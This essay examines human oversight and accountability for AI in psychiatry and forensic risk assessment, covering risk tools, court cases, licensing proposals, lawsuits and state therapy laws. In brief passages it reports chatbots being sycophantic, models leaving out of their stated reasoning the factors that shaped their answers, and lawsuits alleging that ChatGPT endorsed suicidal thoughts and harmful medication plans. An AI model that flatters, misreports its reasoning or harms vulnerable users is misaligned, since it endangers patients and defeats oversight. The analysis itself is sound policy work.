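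In 2012, Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled 73 samples containing nearly 25,000 people. Of those whom violence tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41% went on to be violent, compared with about 9% of those rated as low risk. The 41% is far higher than the 6% for algorithms that predict suicide, mainly because violence was much more common in these samples. But if a court detained everyone rated as moderate or high risk, most of them would not have gone on to be violent.

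Lee and colleagues add that most of the research concerns offenders and forensic patients, so it may not apply when a hospital wants to know whether someone like Ruth, who has committed no crime, is a danger to others. The tools also seem to predict less well in more ethnically mixed samples, and researchers know much more about how well they predict violence than about whether using them prevents it. Machine learning models for predicting violence are in development, and their accuracy varies. Even a model that combines the facts better won't help much if those facts come from the same narrow groups of people.

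### Applying a group's rate to one person

Suppose a tool puts Owen in a band where 40 out of 100 men were violent again within five years. He will either be violent or he won't, so it isn't obvious what a court can infer about him from the 40%. Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in 2007 that the margin of error around one person's risk is so wide that the figure is virtually meaningless.

That goes too far. If a parole board released 100 men from Owen's band and 100 from a band with a rate of 10%, it should expect about 40 men from the first group and 10 from the second to be violent. A board that ignored these figures would make worse decisions about individual men over the year.

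The better objection is that Owen may not be comparable to the men in the table. Perhaps most of them were violent when drunk, while Owen was psychotic and now takes medication that works. The tool doesn't take this into account, so 40% may be much too high for him. The Dutch government's algorithm register, the Algoritmeregister, similarly warns that someone with a high score on the probation service's risk tool may not reoffend and someone with a low score still might. The officer therefore has to write a reasoned judgement and explain how it agrees with or departs from the score.

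Experts who don't use a tool have the same problem. A psychiatrist who says that Owen is dangerous because she's seen many men like him is also reasoning from a group. Her group consists of the patients she happens to remember, and no lawyer can check how many of them were violent.

### How human experts have done in court

In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Before it could sentence him to death, it had to decide whether he would probably commit more violence. Two psychiatrists testified that he would, and one of them, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". Neither had examined him, and both were answering a long hypothetical question that the prosecutor had based on the facts of Barefoot's case.

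The U.S. Supreme Court heard Barefoot's appeal in 1983, the year before Texas executed him. The American Psychiatric Association told the court that psychiatrists who predict long-term dangerousness are wrong about two times out of three. The majority in *Barefoot v. Estelle* allowed the testimony anyway, reasoning that the defence could question the psychiatrists and call its own, and that a jury could then work out whom to believe.

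Barefoot's lawyer could cross-examine Grigson, but the jury still sentenced Barefoot to death. This weakens the argument that an expert must be human because a human can be cross-examined. Cross-examination works only if the lawyer knows which questions to ask and the jury gives less weight to a bad answer. Jurors may well find a doctor who is completely certain more convincing than one who admits doubt.

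Experts' assessments can also favour the side that pays them. In a 2013 study, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two risk tools, Static-99R and a checklist for psychopathy that covers traits such as lack of remorse. The researchers randomly assigned the experts to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. The gap was larger on the checklist, which leaves more to the expert's judgement.

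These experts had met only briefly with a lawyer. In a real case, an expert may work with one side for months and hope for more work from it, and the lawyer can choose an expert whose views are already known. The experiment included none of these conditions, so it may underestimate the problem.

Hudon describes a 2025 review by Buongiorno, Mele and colleagues that identified ten biases in 24 studies of forensic psychiatry. Those that came up most often included gender bias, allegiance to one side, and looking for evidence that confirms a first impression. The review found structured methods more promising than simply being aware of one's biases.

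An actuarial tool is the most structured method, and it gives the same score whichever side is paying, provided nobody distorts the facts entered into it. A language model offers much less protection against bias toward the paying side, because it is sycophantic and sensitive to the wording of a prompt. A lawyer could also run the same file through a chatbot twenty times and show the court only the most helpful answer. Lawyers can already shop around for experts, but using a chatbot this way would be cheaper and would leave no rejected experts for the other side to find.

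### Two risk tools that judges have used

Courts have used risk software for years. The most studied tool is COMPAS, a commercial product common in American criminal courts. Hudon cites an influential 2018 study that found it no more accurate or fair than predictions by people with little or no expertise. The study didn't test experts, so it doesn't show that they predict better than COMPAS.

OxRec is a simpler tool that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to advise judges and prosecutors, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). It had the kind of testing that many psychiatric formulas lack. Its developers built it on a very large Swedish dataset, and researchers checked it on Dutch data before the service adopted it.

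Testing a formula in a study evidently doesn't show that the copy used in practice works. In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate reported that formulas had been swapped in the probation service's version of the tool. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026) explains that the tool had therefore never predicted reoffending accurately, and that the risk was wrong in about a quarter of the service's recommendations. The tool also used variables that could lead to discrimination. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid says the service decided to pause it.

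The probation service had a human in the loop throughout. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026) reported in March that the service had told the government its algorithms were not decisive and served as a "mirror" for the officer's own judgement. But an officer looking at one man's score had little chance of noticing this error, because a wrongly low score looks just like a correctly low one. Comparing thousands of scores with later outcomes, or recalculating a few by hand, would reveal it much more clearly.

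### *State v. Loomis*

In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him as high risk. The judge mentioned this when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score when the company that sold the tool kept its method secret, and that his sentence should be based on him as an individual, not on a group. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence but ruled that judges may consider such scores only if they don't use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also have other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn the judge that the method is secret, that the score is based on groups,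 that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that some studies had raised concerns about how it classified minority offenders. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The court answered the objection about secrecy by saying that Loomis could check whether the facts about him were right. But he could not find out how much each fact counted, so he couldn't argue that the tool gave one of them too much weight. The ban on letting the score decide the sentence is also hard to enforce, because a judge who has read "high risk" can't forget it and can always write down other reasons. A warning about group data has the same weakness, since it calls for caution without specifying how far the judge should move from the score.

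### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, and apply reliable methods reliably. If a psychiatrist uses a risk tool or a language model and then testifies, the rule covers that use too.

Evidence rules leave a gap when AI output is offered without an expert. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, presents an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that, according to ChatGPT, the defendant did it. Proposed Rule 707 would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to such evidence. Some critics feared that the proposal would encourage lawyers to offer AI output without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary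 Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has stalled. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that, after six months of public comment, the committee declined in May 2026 to recommend the rule and rewrote the draft instead. The committee above it sent the draft back for more study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that Ontario is going ahead with its own rules for civil cases.

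Gavazzi expected courts to reject output from software that nobody can explain. Under the rewritten draft, a court should usually reject such output, but an expert could overcome the problem by describing how developers trained the system and showing from validation studies that it rarely makes mistakes. In exceptional cases, a court could accept good test results without an expert. Grigson's prediction had no comparable test results to support it.

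The committee worried that a jury might find it harder to discount AI output when there is no witness to question. It also thought the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them, wouldn't work for AI, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker. Bellin disagrees and would treat AI output repeated by a witness as hearsay, since the exceptions to that rule already give courts a way to decide which evidence to admit.

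Even if the rule passed, it would do little for people in Loomis' position, because the federal rules of evidence mostly don't apply at sentencing, when judges often consider risk scores.

### The European ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to assess a person's risk of committing a crime. *Recital 42* bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on what they have done. Its examples of characteristics include nationality, debts, number of children and type of car.

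The ban's scope depends mostly on the word "solely". Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban doesn't cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Adding a token fact to a profile isn't enough to avoid the ban, because the Commission's guidelines require any other element to be "real, substantial, and meaningful". A system outside the ban counts as high-risk and is subject to human oversight duties. The guidelines are not binding, so courts may interpret "solely" differently.

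For Owen, this probably means that police could not use software to identify him as a future attacker because of his personality and where he lives. After the attack, an examiner could use software to help assess him, since there would be a victim, a spade and witnesses to consider. Predicting reoffending is not automatically exempt. According to the Dutch law journal article *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, the Dutch inspectorate considered OxRec an AI system under the Act, so the Act can cover quite simple formulas as well as language models.

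The ban applies only to AI systems. If a psychiatrist predicted without software, from Owen's personality alone, that he would attack someone, Article 5 would not stop her from telling a court, even if her past predictions of this kind were less accurate than the banned software's.

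## Why someone must answer for a clinical decision

If a psychiatrist wrongly tells a court that a man will attack someone, his lawyer can make her explain herself, and he can complain to her licensing board. Neither is possible with software. Many psychologists see this as a reason to keep a human in charge even if the software predicts violence better than the psychiatrist does.

### Four ways to answer for a mistake

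When a therapist makes a serious mistake, she owes her patient an explanation. A licensing board can discipline her, and a court can order her to pay compensation, though her insurer usually pays it. People may also blame her, and whether that is fair depends on whether she could and should have acted differently.

With a human therapist, all four usually fall on the same person, but software can separate them. Suppose Anna asks for help to "eat healthier" while hiding that she skips meals. She gets a plan with strict targets, follows it and ends up in hospital. Her therapist may have written the plan or copied it from a decision support tool, or Anna may have got it from a chatbot with no clinician involved.

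| | Therapist's own mistake | Therapist follows bad AI advice | Chatbot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving Anna reasons | Therapist | Therapist, who may not know why the tool suggested the plan | Company, which can explain how it built and tested the chatbot but perhaps not why Anna got this plan |
| Professional discipline | Therapist | Therapist; the board has no power over the developer | Nobody, unless a licensed person was responsible for the chatbot |
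| Compensation | Therapist, her insurer or her employer | The same, and possibly the developer | Company, if a court accepts the claim |
| Moral blame | Therapist, if she should have known better | Therapist, if she could have spotted the mistake; otherwise whoever built the tool or made her rely on it | People who released the chatbot, if they knew or should have known of the danger |

A therapist who follows bad advice from software bears nearly as much responsibility as one who makes the same mistake unaided. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a guide from a psychiatric publisher, says that clinicians remain accountable for decisions that AI informs, and warns them about "negligent delegation", or handing over a task carelessly. It also advises them to record when they used AI and how it influenced the decision. Without that record, Anna might never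 learn that her plan came from software.

### The argument for a human decision-maker

Gavazzi calls the situation with autonomous software an "accountability vacuum". Written out as an argument for human decision-makers, his point runs roughly like this:

1. A decision that can gravely harm a patient needs someone who can answer for it.
2. Answering for a decision requires grasping the reasons for it and being open to sanction.
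3. Software does neither.
4. So a human professional must make the decision.

Few people would deny that someone should answer for grave decisions, but patients can be compensated for harm without anyone being found at fault. New Zealand pays for injuries from medical treatment through a public scheme that doesn't require patients to prove fault. Compensation doesn't establish what happened or stop it happening again, though, and New Zealand has a separate commissioner to investigate complaints. An explanation matters most when the state takes away someone's liberty, because people can challenge their detention properly only if they know the reasons for it.

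Whoever answers for a decision may not need to have understood the reasons for it at the time. A hospital answers for a nurse's mistake by investigating it, compensating the patient and changing how the ward works. The directors who do this weren't on the ward and may have learned the nurse's reasons only weeks later.

Software seems unable to answer for itself, at least for now. A language model will give Anna reasons if she asks, but they may be plausible without explaining what produced the plan. Merbis, who replied to Gavazzi's article, thinks newer models are easier to inspect because they write out their reasoning step by step. That reasoning is useful to an auditor, but researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that models often leave out things that influenced their answers. A developer can correct a model by retraining it, which serves some of the purposes of discipline. But a model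 has no career to lose, so the threat of a sanction can only make its developer more careful.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises require that someone can answer for the decision, but that person need not have made it. A supervisor answers for a trainee without approving everything the trainee says to patients. Similarly, a clinic that offers a chatbot for insomnia could answer for choosing it, testing it on patients like its own, deciding who may use it and acting when it goes wrong.

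Gavazzi could reply that one patient's death can end a psychologist's career, while a large company may treat a settlement as a routine expense. This is a good reason to fine companies heavily, or to make a named senior clinician personally answerable for the system, but not to have someone approve every output.

His argument would be stronger if he limited it to decisions that require individual reasons. The clinic could tell Ruth that its system makes a serious mistake with 2 patients in 1,000, but she wants to know why she can't go home tonight. Only someone who has considered her case can tell her, and change the decision if the reasons turn out to be bad. So the argument supports a human decision-maker for detention and for opinions to a court. For a sleep programme, a clinician could instead review the case after a patient complains.

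### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody, not even the firm, could fairly answer for what certain machines do. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that blame requires control, which a person has if she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely between actions. We normally hold the operator responsible if a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning in use, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

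One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its designers made it lean towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. Matthias thinks that nobody can justly be blamed when it diagnoses cancer in a healthy patient, since the programmer did the best he could. An expert cannot check every diagnosis, because the machine is meant for places with no expert. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

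Matthias seems to require too much control before holding someone responsible. The designers knew that some healthy patients would get a false alarm, though not which ones, and they chose that risk. He dismisses error rates as an answer because a rate doesn't guarantee the result in any one case. Yet a psychiatrist who prescribes a drug also knows only how often it harms people, and we still blame her if she prescribes it carelessly.

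In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but for chatbots it is probably the main one. A company could easily have predicted that people with eating disorders would ask for diet plans, even though nobody could have predicted the exact plan Anna received. In 2015 the philosopher Deborah Johnson objected more generally that whether a gap opens depends on human choices. People decide whether to release a machine they can't fully control, and they can settle beforehand who will answer for it.

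Language models also fit Matthias's description imperfectly. Developers usually finish training a model before they release it, so they can test the version that patients will use, though its replies still vary with the conversation. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. Product liability doesn't depend on carelessness, so a patient may get compensation even when nobody deserves blame.

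A gap in responsibility remains for kinds of harm that no careful developer or clinic could have foreseen. A more common difficulty may be that too many people were involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes how people and technology share tasks in complex systems, which makes it hard to work out afterwards who did what. One company might train a model, another adapt it for therapy, a hospital buy it and a therapist use it with Anna, and each could blame the others.

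### Blaming the nearest person

When it is unclear who is responsible for a failure, people often blame whoever was closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

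Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. Two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that led to the first failure and had kept the reactor running. The operators did make mistakes, but Elish argues that looking only at them misses the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

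In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault, since accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers badly, and noted that people lose attention when they watch a machine that nearly always works.

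The same could happen to a therapist whose employer makes her sign off on AI drafts. Suppose a company pays a psychologist to review 200 chatbot conversations a day. She has about two minutes for each, sees only the text, and approves the reply that gives Anna a diet plan. Her name is on the approval, so a licensing board can discipline her, but the manager who set the quota may not hold a licence.

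Blaming the reviewer is fair only if she could have found out that the plan was dangerous, had the training and time to recognise the danger, and was free to reject the plan without risking her job. She also needs to know what sort of mistakes the chatbot makes, or she won't know where to look. Anna's own therapist, who had an hour with her and saw the coat and the evasions, meets these conditions much better than the reviewer. If the therapist copied the plan from a tool without thinking, she deserves much of the blame.

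These are largely the conditions for meaningful oversight, so an employer that doesn't provide them neither protects patients nor has a person it can fairly blame. The reviewer may share some of the blame, since she may have taken the job knowing that two minutes was too little, but most of it belongs to the people who decided that it would be enough.

### One flaw and thousands of patients

Gavazzi warns that one flaw in an AI system can harm thousands of patients, and this is true whoever takes the blame. He adds that detecting the flaw may take a large audit. He also asks whether every patient the system treated would then need reassessment, and who would pay for it, since existing malpractice insurance doesn't account for errors of this kind.

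Suppose 1,000 therapists each assess 100 patients and make a serious mistake with five of them. Together they make 5,000 mistakes of many kinds. An AI system that assesses the same 100,000 patients and gets 3% seriously wrong makes only 3,000 mistakes, but most of them may affect people like Anna, who hide how little they eat. If Anna's therapist misses the problem, a second therapist may notice it, but if the system misses it, a second clinic using the same system will probably miss it too.

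The usual reply is that developers can find and correct a repeated error more easily. A tester can send a system 10,000 versions of Anna's request in an afternoon, but couldn't test a therapist this way. A developer that has kept records can also find and contact everyone who received similar advice. It can then correct the error for every clinic at once, whereas 1,000 therapists would each have to change a habit.

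The reply is right that this is possible, but someone has to do the testing. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's records and found that it had missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The wrong formulas in the Dutch probation service's copy of OxRec also show the need for testing. A correction or other update can also introduce new problems, which reach everyone as fast as a repair would. GPT-5.1, for instance, did worse than GPT-5 on eating disorders.

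A professional who approves each output can do little about this kind of error, because she sees one case at a time. Addressing it requires someone who compares thousands of cases with their outcomes, tests each new version before it is used with patients, and has the power to switch the system off.

### Licensing software like a clinician

There is now regulatory movement towards licensing AI as a practitioner, though Gavazzi wrote in December 2025 that there was none. In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a federal licence for autonomous clinical AI in the medical journal JAMA. Eric Bressman and colleagues had suggested something similar in November 2025. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, at least one bill in Congress would license AI to prescribe medication.

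Bergman described to Penn LDI how the scheme would work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The system would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the American medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision, like a doctor in residency, with clinicians reviewing its cases. After that, it would get a licence for a defined range of work in that setting. For example, it could interview patients about their symptoms and suggest what to do next, but a clinician would still have to approve any prescription. The licence would last a year or two, with monitoring throughout, and the system would hand over anything serious or outside its scope.

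A new federal office, funded by fees from developers, would issue the licences, and its decisions would bind the states. Bergman prefers licensing the system in its setting to reviewing the underlying model, because the risk to patients depends on where and how a clinic uses the system.

The supervised period is the best part of this plan because it tests the system on the clinic's own patients. The exams are much weaker evidence. GPT-4 comfortably passed questions from the medical licensing examination in 2023, but such questions show little about whether software would notice what Anna is hiding. Examiners can assume that a student who passes also has ordinary human abilities, such as remembering last week's conversation, but they can't assume this about software. An exam for therapy would need to include whole courses of treatment, since language models do worst when they have to plan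 one themselves.

Bergman says the institution using the system "carries real responsibility". He wants hospitals to check its performance on their own patients, report harm and decide when to retire it. These duties don't settle who compensates Anna if the hospital does everything properly and the system still harms her. A legislature could make the developer pay, or require both developer and hospital to carry insurance before anyone gets a licence.

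When a psychologist loses her licence, her patients have to find someone else, and other psychologists see the consequences of behaving as she did. Revoking the licence of a popular AI system could leave 50,000 people without treatment at once, so regulators might hesitate to do it and would need a plan for moving patients to other care. The licence would also have to cover only one version of the software and take the developer's record into account, or the company could make small changes and apply again under a new name. Short licences help a little because the developer has to show at each renewal that the system still works.

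Much depends on who writes the rules. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would create a licensing board of technologists and clinicians. The board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market. A minority could therefore block a restriction after patients had been harmed. Bressman warned states against letting developers set the terms, and both he and Bergman want a national standard instead of 50 different ones. But an office that depends on developers' fees might also become reluctant to refuse developers.

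Licensing software in this way is more like certifying a product and permitting someone to use it than admitting a new member to a profession. That doesn't make it a bad idea, but the licence won't make anyone accountable unless the law also names the people and companies who must explain failures and pay for them.

### Lawsuits over chatbot harm

Courts are already deciding some questions of responsibility. ChatGPT is not a licensed professional, so families who sue have relied mainly on product liability and ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. In one of the best-known cases, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their complaint that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist". They say OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them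 to a human reviewer, just as it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge combined *Raine* and similar cases for pretrial proceedings. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases described in the consolidation motion involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

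In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, claims that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. In April a judge refused to pause the suit while a state court deals with the mother's death, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Some plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT was acting as a clinician. The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose, call it an unlicensed medical adviser, according to the Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the medication that kept her alive. If a court accepts this argument, it may have to decide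 whether to compare a chatbot with a competent professional, a question Gavazzi thought nobody had answered.

Other suits extend the reasoning of *Tarasoff*. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, say OpenAI should have reported the shooter because it had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning". In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it couldn't have known looks harder to make in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the company's own system had flagged the account.

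Companies also dispute that product liability applies at all. Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes Google's argument that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for such claims. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. Families must also prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which will be difficult if the person was already very ill.

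State governments can bring a different kind of claim. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds, particularly when addressing parents. Because this charge concerns what the company told the public, it may not require proof of what caused any one death. Florida had sued in June, so similar claims are now before courts in nine states.

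Four more people sued in San Francisco on the same day. One case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on 1 December that the families were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. Before any trial, they can seek OpenAI's internal documents, which may show what the company knew.

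## What laws and professional rules require of the human

The families suing OpenAI want courts to decide who pays after someone has died. Legislators and regulators have tried to act earlier by reserving some work for licensed people, requiring professionals to approve what AI produces, and imposing duties on the companies that build it. Much of this law relies on a human check, but hardly any of it specifies what the checker must do.

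### Work reserved for licensed people

Illinois and Nevada acted first, in 2025. The governor of Illinois signed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* that August (DLA Piper, 2025). It bars individuals and companies from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it.

A therapist may still use AI for scheduling and billing, for keeping her notes, and for tracking progress in anonymised data. Route Fifty's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that Illinois has completely banned AI in behavioural health. But the Act forbids her to let AI do four things:

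1. make independent therapeutic decisions
2. interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication
3. generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without her review and approval
4. detect emotions or mental states

Under the Illinois Act, a therapist's approval makes a difference only to AI-generated recommendations and treatment plans. Letting a therapy chatbot talk with her clients while she monitors it, an arrangement called a human on the loop, is illegal however well she supervises. The Act doesn't address a therapist who edits an AI draft and sends it to a client under her own name, but this is probably legal because the software doesn't interact with the client directly.

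The Act's effect on ChatGPT is harder to determine. If Anna asks it at home for help to "eat healthier", the conversation could count as therapy, which the Act defines as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health. But the Act exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. OpenAI would probably rely on that exemption, although a conversation isn't obviously a "material". The Act also exempts religious counselling and peer support, but software can't count as a peer because peer support has to come from people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction.

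The Act's list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and psychiatric nurses but expressly excludes physicians. The four bans apply to "a licensed professional", so read literally, they don't restrict a psychiatrist who uses AI. The same literal reading would also stop psychiatrists from giving therapy at all, which the legislators almost certainly didn't intend.

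After a hearing, the state can fine a person or company up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. This partly answers Gavazzi's complaint that nobody can discipline the companies behind AI. But $10,000 is trivial for a large company unless the state counts each conversation as a violation.

Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont joined the first two states in 2026 (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026). These bans mostly rest on states' power to license mental health professionals, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Maine treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. Tennessee's law mainly targets companies that present AI as a qualified mental health professional. Colorado allows only licensed professionals to deliver psychotherapy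 and also bans marketing a chatbot as equivalent to a licensed professional (Becker's Behavioral Health, *6 states regulating AI in mental health*).

California reserves work for licensed people in more general terms. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) gives the text of a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Under this law, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices may not let AI independently perform any clinical function legally reserved for a licensed person, or use it to direct unlicensed staff in such work. Psychotherapy generally requires a licence in California, so a clinic probably can't hand a whole course of therapy to a chatbot. The ban doesn't apply to companies that sell chatbots directly to the public, but they must comply with an earlier law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which prohibits AI from implying that it holds a health care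 licence.

### Review and approval

SB 903, a stricter California bill on therapy, took its name and much of its wording from the Illinois Act. Its sponsors were associations of psychologists, family therapists and mental health providers, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate by 40 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1, but Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed AB 1979.

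GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text, which would have made approval far more important than it is in Illinois. With a licensed professional's review and approval, AI could have made therapeutic decisions, conversed with patients, produced diagnoses, detected emotions and decided how urgently someone needed therapy.

| Law | May AI conduct therapeutic conversations? | What must a professional check? |
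|---|---|---|
| Illinois (2025) | No | Recommendations and treatment plans |
| Nevada (2025) | No | Any paperwork AI produces, before relying on it |
| Utah, HB 452 (2025) | Yes, if the chatbot discloses that it is software | No case-by-case check |
| Colorado (2026) | No | Administrative and supporting uses, with "oversight" |
| California, SB 903 (vetoed in 2026) | With review and approval, or with federal authorisation as a medical device | Decisions, diagnoses, treatment plans, emotion detection and triage |
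| California, AB 1979 (signed in 2026) | Not by itself in a clinic, where the work needs a licence | Nothing specific, but the clinic must leave her free to use her own judgement |

It isn't clear what a professional would have had to approve under SB 903 when AI talked with a patient. She might have had to approve every reply before the patient saw it, which would have made a live conversation nearly impossible, or she might have had to approve the chatbot only once. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) reports industry critics' warnings that clinicians would become a bottleneck. That would be a serious problem if they had to approve every reply, but a small one if they approved the chatbot only once.

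The bill's list of people who could give approval included supervised trainees and social work interns. An intern who was still learning to diagnose might therefore have approved an AI system's diagnosis.

SB 903 addressed one unfairness that Elish describes, in which the nearest person takes the blame. If an employer required a therapist to use a tool, and she broke the rules solely because of a feature she couldn't control, her licensing board could not have disciplined her. The employer would have been responsible for using the tool lawfully. The psychologist with 200 conversations to review each day might still have been disciplined if her problem came from that quota, because a quota isn't a feature of the software.

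AB 1979, which did become law, requires clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that professionals keep the ability to exercise independent judgement when using AI advice. This protects a psychiatrist who disagrees with a recommendation to send Ruth home. It does not cover a psychiatrist who agrees every time without looking at the evidence, because she still has the ability to judge independently even if she never uses it.

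Another California bill from 2026, AB 2575, would let health workers complain to the state if an employer punished them for overriding a decision support system or for relying on it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It would also stop a developer or hospital from arguing that it isn't liable because a clinician failed to override bad advice. If Anna's therapist copied a dangerous plan from a tool, the developer could not avoid liability just by blaming the therapist.

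Professional bodies give similar instructions in softer language. The World Medical Association's October 2025 statement on AI calls for a physician in the loop who keeps responsibility for the final decision. The American Psychological Association's (APA) 2025 guidance for practitioners tells psychologists to evaluate AI output critically and not to let it replace their own judgement. A separate APA health advisory from the same year warns the public not to rely on chatbots and wellness apps in place of qualified care. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify whether a therapist should check an AI summary against the recording or whether reading it through is enough.

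### Decisions that software may not make alone in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way, as detention does. A hospital can rely on some exceptions, such as the patient's explicit consent, but must then provide safeguards, which usually include the chance to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data.

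Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a hospital cannot avoid Article 22 just by having someone sign at the end. That person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Britain has since put the test into statute in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as automated if there is no meaningful human involvement.

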